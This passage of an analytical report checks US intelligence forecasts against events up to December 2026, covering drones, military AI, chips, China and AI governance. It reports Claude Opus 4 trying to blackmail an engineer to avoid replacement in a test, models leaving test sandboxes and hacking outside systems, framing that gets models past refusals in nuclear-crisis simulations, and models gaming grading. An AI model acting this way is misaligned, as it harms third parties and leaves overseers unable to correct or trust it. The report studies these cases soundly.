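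Patterson also doubts that the countries with the best models will necessarily gain the most. A country with flexible labour markets and sound public finances could benefit from models that someone else developed. The NIC had allowed for this when it wrote that applications would spread to nearly every region.

The claim could prove more accurate in fields where data from the public web is of little use. Hospital records and a taxi company's recordings of difficult junctions are not available to everyone, and robots will need data that hardly anyone has yet. With 14 years left in the forecast, the evidence from language models is not enough to judge the claim for all AI.

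### Factories and the route out of poverty

In 2017 the NIC feared that automation would bring simple manufacturing back to rich countries, which would close off poor countries' usual route to development. If this were happening on a large scale, rich countries should be buying most of the robots.

Asia accounted for 74 percent of new industrial robots in 2024, Europe for 16 percent and the Americas for 9 percent, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The federation's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) reports that China alone took 54 percent and has about 2 million robots in operation.

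Automation in China could hurt poor countries in a way that the NIC did not describe. As Chinese wages rose, many economists expected simple manufacturing to move to countries such as Bangladesh and Ethiopia, as it had earlier moved to China. If Chinese factories replace expensive workers with robots, less of this work has to move. But China has only 166 robots per 10,000 workers, which ranks 22nd in the world, so most of its factory work still depends on people. Sewing is also much harder to automate than welding, because cloth bends and slips.

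Robot numbers are only indirect evidence for the NIC's claim. To confirm it, researchers would have to show that poor countries are gaining fewer factory jobs than they otherwise would, and that the cause is automation rather than trade or competition from established exporters, which Dani Rodrik blamed in 2016.

Language models add a risk that the NIC did not consider in this context. In India and the Philippines, call centres and software work for foreign companies had offered an alternative to manufacturing as a way into better-paid work. Customer service and programming are among the occupations most exposed to AI, so these opportunities could shrink before those in manufacturing do.

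## Military and geopolitical claims compared with events since 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and both sides have since built millions of drones. The war has tested the NIC's military claims more severely than the labour market has tested its economic ones. Its claims about the balance of power have been tested more slowly, mainly by competition between American and Chinese AI companies. The verdicts again refer to events up to December 2026.

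| Claim | Report | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|
| Small groups could use civilian drones as weapons | 2012 | Borne out |
| Unmanned weapons lower the threshold for conflict | 2017 | Partly borne out: small attacks start more easily, but the loss of a drone provokes less retaliation |
| AI gives strong advantages to armed forces that adopt it | 2021 | Borne out in battle, but not decisive when both sides have it |
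| Military AI increases the risk of unintended escalation | 2021 | Too early; language models escalate readily in simulations |
| Technology's centre of gravity moves east and south | 2012 | Borne out for China, not for the south |
| Countries with technical leadership set the standards | 2017 | Borne out for technical formats, contradicted for law |
| The technology race is bound up with US-China rivalry | 2021 | Borne out |
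| Companies and governments clash over sensitive technology | 2021 | Borne out |
| AI applications spread rapidly to nearly every region | 2021 | Borne out for using AI, not for building the best models |

### Drones in the hands of small groups

The NIC's 2012 warning that terrorists could arm civilian drones had come true by 2016, when at least a dozen drones dropped grenades and homemade bombs on US special forces fighting Islamic State in Mosul. *The Future of the Battlefield*, a companion paper to the NIC's 2021 report, cites the case. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on Israeli observation towers around Gaza before its fighters broke through the fence. The Houthis in Yemen then attacked merchant ships in the Red Sea with missiles and longer-range drones, and many shipping companies sent their vessels around Africa instead.

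The NIC also made the broader claim that small groups would gain means of large-scale violence that only states had possessed. The evidence for this is weaker. A hobby drone carries a few pounds of explosives, enough to disable a guard post but not to devastate a town. The Houthis are a poor example of a small group, since they govern millions of people and receive much of their technology from Iran.

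Ukraine's security service came closest to demonstrating the broader claim. In June 2025 it used 117 short-range drones, smuggled deep into Russia in lorries, to hit strategic bombers on their airfields. The operation took a state about a year and a half to prepare, but a well-funded armed group could probably buy similar equipment.

### What AI does in these wars

News reports often use "AI drone" for a remotely piloted aircraft, one that can guide itself in the last stage of flight, and one that chooses its own target. These aircraft differ in how much a person controls.

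Human pilots steer many of the drones in Ukraine by radio while watching a video feed. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, says drones carry out about 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Fedorov is campaigning for an "Army of Robots", so he is not a neutral source. His figure also does not show how much AI the drones use, and a piloted drone may use none.

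Russian and Ukrainian jammers drown out the radio link with noise, often just before the drone arrives. Guidance in the last stage of flight is a remedy for this and works roughly as follows:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target and marks it on the screen.
2. Software on the drone follows the marked object from one video frame to the next.
3. If the link fails, the software steers the drone the rest of the way.

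A person still chooses what to hit. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, dates the large-scale use of this guidance to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for mid-range ones. The cheapest version of one Ukrainian guidance module costs $150, according to The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026). Suppose a $500 drone hits its target one time in five, so that each hit costs $2,500. The module raises the drone's price to $650, but if it doubles the hit rate, each hit costs $1,625.

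Other software proposes targets for people to consider. The head of Ukraine's military AI centre told The Strategist that one program for analysing battlefield video detects about 70 percent of enemy equipment, taking about 2.2 seconds per target. He did not say how often it raises false alarms.

The best-known example from the Middle East is Lavender, an Israeli system. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is right, a person approved each strike but had no time to learn why the software had picked that name.

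Fully autonomous weapons seem to be rare. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) found that AI systems in Ukraine typically did not find, select and attack targets independently. The technology had advanced by December 2026. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator.

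Whether anyone has already used autonomous weapons depends on the definition. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines them as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention, and its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls them "already a reality". Al-Monitor (2026) reports that experts have not confirmed any use of fully autonomous weapons directly against people. Both can be true, because a drone that selects and attacks a fuel truck by itself meets the ICRC's definition.

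In its companion paper, the NIC thought autonomous weapons might roam the battlefield and make their own targeting decisions by 2040. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, considers a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them plausible within a few years. The NIC again got the direction right but seems to have overestimated how long the change would take.

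### Strong advantages for armies that adopt AI

The NIC wrote in 2021 that AI would give strong advantages to countries that build it into their armed forces. In 2026 Ukraine used mid-range drones with AI guidance for the last stage of flight to attack Russian supply lines more than 100 kilometres behind the front, which jamming had previously protected better. This advantage came from AI rather than just from having more drones.

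But Russia adapted by becoming the first to use large numbers of drones that trail an optical fibre, which cannot be jammed. Its newer strike drones recognise targets and guide themselves too. The Strategist judges that Ukraine is still ahead but that the race is only beginning. It also notes that many manufacturers rushed to deploy AI targeting systems earlier in the war, not all of which proved effective, so adopting AI is not an advantage in itself.

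After almost five years neither side has won. The NIC's companion paper was more accurate on this point than the claim about advantages. It predicted that new weapons would make wars deadlier but not necessarily more decisive, and warned that leaders often start wars wrongly believing they have a technology that will win quickly.

### Do unmanned weapons make governments readier to fight?

The NIC argued in 2017 that unmanned weapons lower the threshold for conflict because an attacker risks fewer of its own people. Researchers have since separated the question of whether drones make a government more likely to use force in the first place from the question of whether they make a crisis more likely to escalate.

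On the first question, most of the evidence supports the NIC. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) reviews studies in which US presidents, officials and members of the public were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. In a dozen-scenario wargame described in CNAS's *Proliferated Drones*, drones let states and armed groups use force where they might otherwise have lacked the resources or the will.

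Lin-Greenberg tested the second question with 28 people who had military experience, divided at random into seven teams. The teams played US military planners in a dispute between two invented countries. In every game, a missile brought down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that it was an unarmed drone, and the other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died. The scenario was otherwise identical, and each team had 30 minutes to propose a response.

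All three teams that had lost a crew proposed military strikes, but none of the four that had lost a drone did; those teams preferred diplomatic protests, sanctions, fighter escorts or a show of force. Seven teams is a very small sample, but if the type of aircraft made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams proposing strikes were exactly the three that had lost crews. A separate survey of military officers gave similar results.

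The wargame participants were planners rather than elected leaders, and they did not have to live with the consequences of their decisions. But real events show a similar pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia did not visibly retaliate. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria.

This restraint depends on nobody dying. In January 2024 an Iran-backed militia killed three American soldiers in Jordan with a drone, and the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response. The victim's casualties seem to matter at least as much for what happens next as the attacker's, which were the subject of the NIC's argument.

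Vercesi (2026), in *The Remote Revolution*, summarises Lin-Greenberg's more recent view that drones make confrontations more frequent but generally less intense. This fits well with an incident in September 2025, when about twenty Russian drones entered Poland, NATO aircraft shot some down, and Poland asked its allies for formal consultations. Russia denied targeting Poland. It is very unlikely that Russia would have sent twenty crewed aircraft, and very likely that NATO would have reacted more strongly if it had.

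The NIC's claim was partly right. It fits raids and border incidents best, but it does not explain the largest war of the period, which Russia began by sending well over 100,000 soldiers into Ukraine at great risk to their lives.

### Language models in simulated crises

No government has publicly blamed AI for starting or widening a conflict between states, so the NIC's 2021 warning about unintended escalation has not been tested directly. Researchers have instead run simulations in which language models make decisions for fictional countries.

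Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model also played one against itself, making 21 games with 329 turns in all. In each turn, a model went through three stages:

1. It assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's credibility.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move and stated how confident it was.
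3. It chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match.

The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models received written descriptions of them without numbers, so they had to infer which were more serious. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only the side that had made the move that it was an accident. The opponent had to guess whether the move was deliberate, much like the AI advisers in the NIC's 2017 story about India and Pakistan.

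The models bluffed, and they often reasoned carefully about what the other side believed. But threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model gave way or withdrew, even when losing badly, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. All-out nuclear attacks were rare.

Accounts of the study differ on what the models did in 95 percent of the simulated crises. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports that they threatened nuclear strikes, while Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that they used nuclear weapons, mostly smaller battlefield ones.

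The effect of deadlines is more useful to anyone considering such a system. Claude won all its games against other models without a time limit, but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none without a time limit and three-quarters with one. It seemed passive in open-ended crises, but would use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant certain defeat. An army that tested it only without deadlines would have thought it much more cautious than it was.

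Payne cites earlier studies that also found language models aggressive. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China crisis scenario and found the models significantly more aggressive. The framing of the scenario also strongly affected the models' decisions.

Framing also affects whether a model will answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike*, a 2026 experiment, gave nine models the same crisis and varied only the language. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A model's refusal to discuss nuclear strikes is therefore poor evidence that it would be restrained as an adviser.

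None of this shows that AI will cause a war. The models played the role of leaders rather than advising them, and may have responded as if the crisis were a game to win. Newer models have since replaced all three that Payne tested. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over any use of nuclear weapons, as the US commission on AI had urged in 2021. Their statement did not cover conventional weapons or software that advises the people making nuclear decisions.

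### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The NIC expected governments to struggle to agree on limits to military AI, and they have. After a week of UN-backed talks in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, participants agreed to keep talking for two more years and to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they did not commit to binding rules.

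Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted them to begin by the end of 2026. But the talks take place under a convention on conventional weapons that 128 countries have ratified, and its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Campaigners accused Russia and the United States of opposing stronger language.

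The practical problems the NIC listed in 2021 exist, but the main obstacle in Geneva seems to have been that countries developing the weapons want to remain free to do so. The NIC thought a frightening crisis might eventually change their minds, but the war in Ukraine has not yet done so.

### Who sets the standards

In 2017, the NIC expected that countries with technical leadership would gain the power to set international standards and ethical limits for research. In the Geneva talks, leading military powers instead used their influence to prevent rules.

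The European Union has none of the very strongest AI developers, but it adopted a broad AI law in 2024. The law applies to foreign companies that offer their systems in the EU, so the EU gained influence through its large market rather than its technology.

The NIC's claim is more accurate for technical formats than for laws, because engineers choose a format that works and that others use, while a government can pass a law without having built the technology. In November 2024 the American company Anthropic published a common method for connecting language models to other software, and its rivals OpenAI and Google adopted it within months.

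For *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, published in July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations asked more than 350 experts to rate, on a scale from 0 to 100, how coherent AI governance would be in 2035. More than 80 percent gave a score below 50, and the average was 32.

### Why chips became a strategic resource

The NIC's 2021 report emphasised data as the scarce input to AI and barely mentioned computing power. Governments have since competed mainly over chips. Developers need chips both to train models and to run them, and a model that reasons at length or works as an agent for hours uses far more computing power than one that gives a short answer. With more chips, developers can train better models and get more work from each one.

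Chips are also easier for a government to control than data or ideas. Anyone can copy a text collection or read a research paper, but an advanced chip is a physical object that only a few companies can make. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the advanced chips used for AI. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules a year later, after Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips that stayed within the limits. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip though not its newest, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue.

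Nvidia had argued for years that US export controls on chips would only encourage Chinese competitors. The NIC had expected this kind of conflict between governments and companies but had overlooked the chips at its centre.

### How far China is behind

The best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters and run them. The best American models are closed and available only through the developer's service. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka compared the two groups' benchmark scores. On 3 December 2026 China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, from Amazon, was about six months behind.

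The gap depends on the task. In October the research group Epoch AI put the best open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so their real lead is longer than the public scores suggest.

Three months is a small lead after four years of export controls, and the two governments disagree about why it is so small. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, of copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation. To distil a model, a company sends it many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products.

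According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice. One US official called it the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people who knew the Chinese companies' work considered it one factor among several. If distillation explains most of the progress, China would find it hard to take the lead, because a company can copy only what someone else has already built. But export controls will delay China less than Washington hopes if Chinese engineers have mainly learned to do more with fewer chips.

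In 2012 the NIC expected technology's centre of gravity to keep moving from the West to the East and South, as companies, ideas and money flowed to developing countries. China's AI models and its purchase of more than half of the world's new industrial robots support the predicted shift to the East. There is less evidence of a shift to the South. India and Brazil have many programmers and users, but neither they nor any African country has a company that competes with the leading American and Chinese developers.

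The same evidence only partly supports the 2021 claim that AI applications would spread rapidly to nearly every region. The applications have spread, and open-weight models let a company in Nairobi run a system only months behind the best without anyone's permission. But very few companies can build the best models. The experts the CFR surveyed were divided on whether this will last. By 2035, 54 percent expected dozens of states and other groups to have that ability, while 46 percent expected only two or three to have it. Only a tenth gave an answer near the middle of the scale.

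### Cybersecurity and cryptography

In its companion paper to the 2021 report, the NIC noted that cheap cyber tools let small countries and groups achieve results that once required expensive weapons. AI strengthens this point, because a model that can find a flaw in a program can help either to repair it or to exploit it. Defenders benefit if they look for flaws first, but a hospital or water company may take months to install a repair. They have roughly until open-weight models catch up with the leading closed models, when attackers can run similar abilities on their own computers without a developer watching for misuse.

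In 2026 AI also began to affect cryptography, which protects messages, payments and state secrets. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a model working with one researcher found a serious weakness in a proposed digital signature standard that experts had examined for two years. The standard was not yet in use, and its designers withdrew it the next day.

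In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings, but they did not announce a pause.

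The NIC expected powerful companies to resist governments mainly because they wanted to sell their technology everywhere. In this case, two companies held back discoveries they could have published, and the government still wanted them to do less research. The NIC also expected governments to regulate the largest firms like public utilities or break them up. The United States has done neither to its leading AI developers, and its code-breaking agency had to ask these two companies to do less research.

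## Loss of control in official assessments since 2022, and the cancelled 2025 edition

In 2021 the NIC listed "runaway AI" as an existential risk without explaining the phrase. The next *Global Trends*, due in 2025, could have explained it and would have been the first edition since the release of ChatGPT. The NIC's forecasters wrote a draft, but the Director of National Intelligence rejected it and closed their group. US officials have since addressed human control over AI again, in an annual threat assessment and in a voluntary agreement with AI companies.

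### The cancelled edition

The forecasters worked in the NIC's Strategic Futures Group. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, abolished the group in August 2025 as part of a reorganisation that she expected to shrink her office by nearly half.

ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the reorganisation gives two reasons. One is that the group had neglected its purpose, which was mainly to produce a *Global Trends* report every four years. The other is that Gabbard's team had reviewed the 2025 draft and found that it broke professional standards for political ends and conflicted with every one of Trump's priorities for national security.

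These reasons are hard to reconcile, since the group had written the report that was due. The fact sheet doesn't quote the draft or identify which standard it broke. The standards are public and appear in *Analytic Standards*, the directive that contains the official scale of probability words. They require analysis to be objective and independent of political considerations. A draft would break them if it left out evidence to suit one party, but not if it merely contradicted the president's priorities, and suppressing it for that reason would itself be hard to justify under the directive. Nobody can tell which happened without reading the draft.

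Former officials told *The New York Times* that the draft's warnings about climate change had become an obstacle for an administration that supports fossil fuels, according to SAN's *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, denied that the series ever had a political agenda. In *The National Interest*, former CIA officer Paul Pillar called the decision suppression. Sullivan is not a neutral witness, because the group did much of its work on the draft while he was in the White House, and Gabbard's team was not neutral either.

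The dispute has been about climate change. Neither the fact sheet nor SAN mentions what the draft said about AI, so they give no reason to think AI played any part in the decision. Nor do they show whether the draft went beyond the two words the NIC wrote in 2021.

A later administration could restart the series, but not quickly. SAN notes that each edition usually appears soon after a new administration takes office, following months of work under the outgoing one. An administration that took office in January 2029 would first have to recruit a new team. If that team needed two years, as the NIC did for the 2017 report, the next edition would appear in 2031, a decade after the last.

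The closure was part of a wider move away from long-range work. Gabbard also told the intelligence community's research agency to concentrate on near-term problems instead of long-term concepts that might never become relevant. This makes some sense for AI, which changes so fast that a report prepared over two years is partly out of date when it comes out, as the 2021 report's section on AI was. But a government that wants to inspect advanced AI systems has to train inspectors and agree on tests years in advance, and a twelve-month forecast is little help in deciding whether to begin.

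### What the Annual Threat Assessments contain

The NIC itself survived the reorganisation. It prepares the Annual Threat Assessment, an unclassified report on dangers to the United States that Congress requires each year. Unlike *Global Trends*, the assessment looks mainly at the next year and gives the official view of the whole intelligence community, so its statements about AI commit the CIA and the other agencies.

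In the 2024 assessment, the intelligence community warned that AI and biotechnology were spreading faster than companies and governments could shape norms and prevent dangerous outcomes. "Dangerous outcomes" could include accidents, misuse and loss of control. In the 2025 assessment, the intelligence community treated AI largely as a contest with China, which it expected to try to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030.

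ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, published in March 2026, is more direct. The agencies wrote that people must "maintain control of the machines and how AI is used". They added that military and intelligence uses of AI carry risks, and that careful engineering must reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before wide deployment.

This passage comes close to naming loss of control, but its first sentence combines two problems. One is that people may no longer be able to correct or stop a machine. The other is losing control of how AI is used, which happens when a criminal or a hostile government obtains it, even if the machine obeys every order. The agencies did not separate the two or describe how either might happen.

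The agencies also did not say how likely anyone is to lose control. Elsewhere in the assessment they used the official vocabulary for likelihood, writing for example that foreign hackers "almost certainly" will continue their attacks. The sentence about control has no such word because it is a recommendation about the importance of control rather than a judgment about a threat.

The agencies listed greater autonomy for uncrewed vehicles among the things AI could offer the armed forces, then warned of autonomy's risks a few lines later. Both can be true, since a drone that needs no pilot can be useful and still do something its owner did not want. But the assessment gives no indication of how much autonomy would be too much.

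Most of the passage is about competition. The sentence on human control is followed immediately by a paragraph on the advantage of moving first, and the agencies then describe China as the most capable competitor. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) likewise found that the assessment increasingly describes AI in strategic terms, and noted that it omits disinformation. The agencies had clearly learned more about advanced chips since the 2021 report, as they gave them a paragraph of their own and explained that the largest models depend on them.

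### Models that acted against people's wishes

When the NIC wrote its three reports, the argument that a machine might resist correction was still theoretical. Developers have since seen some of the behaviour it predicts.

In a 2025 test, Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company and let it discover that the company planned to replace it. The model often tried to blackmail the engineer responsible. This fits the argument that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down. But Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model little choice except blackmail or accepting its replacement, so the test showed that the behaviour was possible without showing that it was common.

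In July, the American advocacy group ARI (2026) published a letter from AI leaders that cites this test. The letter responded to a security incident that occurred during an OpenAI model evaluation and involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to the letter, such incidents show that the most advanced models sometimes act against their developers' intentions, and that current safeguards may be too weak to stop them.

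Several similar incidents became public in 2026. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Meta and OpenAI also disclosed tests in which models went beyond their test environments. In September, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

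People could still switch the model off in all these cases, so none was a loss of control in the full sense. They were closer to accidents, since the models did things their developers had not wanted.

### The House committee's "failure of imagination"

The House Intelligence Committee discussed AI in a report on how well the country had corrected the intelligence failures behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. News coverage described the report as a warning that a "failure of imagination" about AI could lead to a comparable disaster.

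The phrase comes from the 9/11 Commission, and a witness, Ben Buchanan, applied it to AI. According to International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026), he told the committee that before 2001 the government had failed to take seriously "a threat that did not fit existing categories", and that AI presents a similar challenge. Buchanan, now a professor at Johns Hopkins University, wrote *The AI Triad*, the 2020 paper on the importance of computing power.

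His description fits loss of control well. The NIC had categories for hostile states, terrorists, companies and natural disasters, but an AI system that its makers cannot stop belongs to none of them. Buchanan drew a different lesson, telling the committee that the potential threat was one reason for the United States to keep its lead in AI and do everything in its power to deny China the same capabilities.

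In the passages International Business Times quotes, the committee discusses adversaries who use AI for hacking, propaganda and gathering information. These are serious forms of misuse, and the NIC had already described most of them in 2021. Keeping AI from China would reduce the risk of Chinese misuse, but it would not stop an American company from losing control of its own system. A race to stay ahead might also leave that company less time for testing.

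### The White House accord

The 2026 incidents led the White House to deal with AI companies directly. On 4 August it met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, which resulted in a voluntary framework for the most advanced models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not publish the framework and that this annoyed smaller developers.

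On 29 September President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a public document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage, so the accord is about AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. The title is misleading for anyone who knows the term from Nick Bostrom's book, where superintelligence means a mind far beyond any human one.

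Mascellino sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying such models should have:

1. The company monitors each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. It watches for risks involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and makes sure that models do not enter computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
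3. An independent outside auditor checks the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The accord goes further than any of the NIC's reports because it treats alignment as something a company has to monitor and asks outsiders to check the work. If every company did this well, the checks would probably catch some problems before they became dangerous.

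But a company can have all four layers and still release a model that it cannot reliably control. The company decides what its controls should do, and the auditor checks whether they do it. None of the terms that Mascellino lists sets a level of risk at which a company must stop training, or requires it to prove that it can shut a model down. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so the government gains no power to delay a release, though the accord mentions that laws might eventually make sense.

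Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

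A voluntary promise can have some legal force in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has done so against firms that broke their own privacy policies. It might try the same with a company that advertised outside audits and never arranged any, though the penalty would be for the false statement rather than for an unsafe model.

### The task force

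Five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. He chose Jay Clayton, Gabbard's successor as Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which had closed its long-range forecasting group a year earlier, thus gained a leading part in AI policy.

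Trump said the task force's purpose is to make sure that America continues to lead in AI and that all Americans benefit. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reports that it also has orders to prevent "overregulation". Neither aim rules out work on loss of control, but an official who proposed delaying a powerful model would have to argue against both.

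The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, as Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, first reported. That started a period of 120 days, ending on 12 February 2027, in which it has to work out how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes three further steps:

- The president's science advisers will write a report on AI risks. One of its three subjects is "model control and accountability"; the others are cybersecurity and infrastructure, and biosecurity and dual-use applications.
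- The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, will build a system through which companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems.
- Clayton and the National Cyber Director will run a working group on the accord.

The scientists' report could become the most detailed official US discussion of loss of control since the 2016 White House document, which advised that such long-term concerns should have little influence on policy. But "model control" could mean something narrower, such as who has access to a model.

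The reporting system may matter more in the short run. A company that discovers its model has broken into someone else's computers has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and other developers can't learn from an incident they never hear about. The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned all companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrections, but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at the October meeting.

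On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four goals of the accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. This is the most definite commitment so far, because anyone will be able to check in January whether they did it. The value of the audits is less certain. Companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit their finances, but those accountants follow detailed rules and can lose their licences. AI auditors have no comparable rules yet, and under the accord the companies themselves will meet to develop standards.

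Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work if the government takes an active part in it.

### How serious is the risk now?

Basu reports that the AI company Anthropic warned potential investors in a leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But companies have legal reasons to list every serious risk there, so the warning does not show how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is.

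Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, Forbes Australia reported. He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. A model trained this way may behave well only where good behaviour earns a good score.

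Christiano's forecast gives an event and a date, November 2029, which is more than the NIC gave for "runaway AI". But readers can interpret "high" differently, the same weakness Sherman Kent found in "serious possibility". Many people would call a 10 percent chance of an AI takeover high, while others would use the word only for something more likely than not. The forecast could still have been reasonable if no takeover has happened by the end of 2029.

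The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI will transform society, but expect it to take decades, as electricity did, because organisations change more slowly than software. They also distinguish a system's intelligence from its power, arguing that no model, however intelligent, can do much damage unless people give it access to money, machinery or important decisions. They expect businesses to give a model that access only after it has proved reliable in less important work. They think people can keep control with familiar methods, such as limiting a system's permissions, monitoring it and building in ways to stop it.

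This is a useful correction to arguments that go straight from intelligence to takeover. It also explains why a model that can do a day's programming has not been put in charge of a power station. Its weak point is the assumption that models get access only after they prove reliable. In Anthropic's four cases, models entered other organisations' systems from environments meant for evaluating them, before anyone had decided to trust them with that access. Competing companies may also grant access before a model has proved reliable, and the report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal warnings suggests this worry is realistic.

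Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Christiano mainly about how much time regulators have. If AI spreads through the economy over decades, regulators can learn from small failures and tighten the rules after each one. If Christiano is right, regulators have three years, and the task force will spend the first few months deciding how the government should handle the technology.
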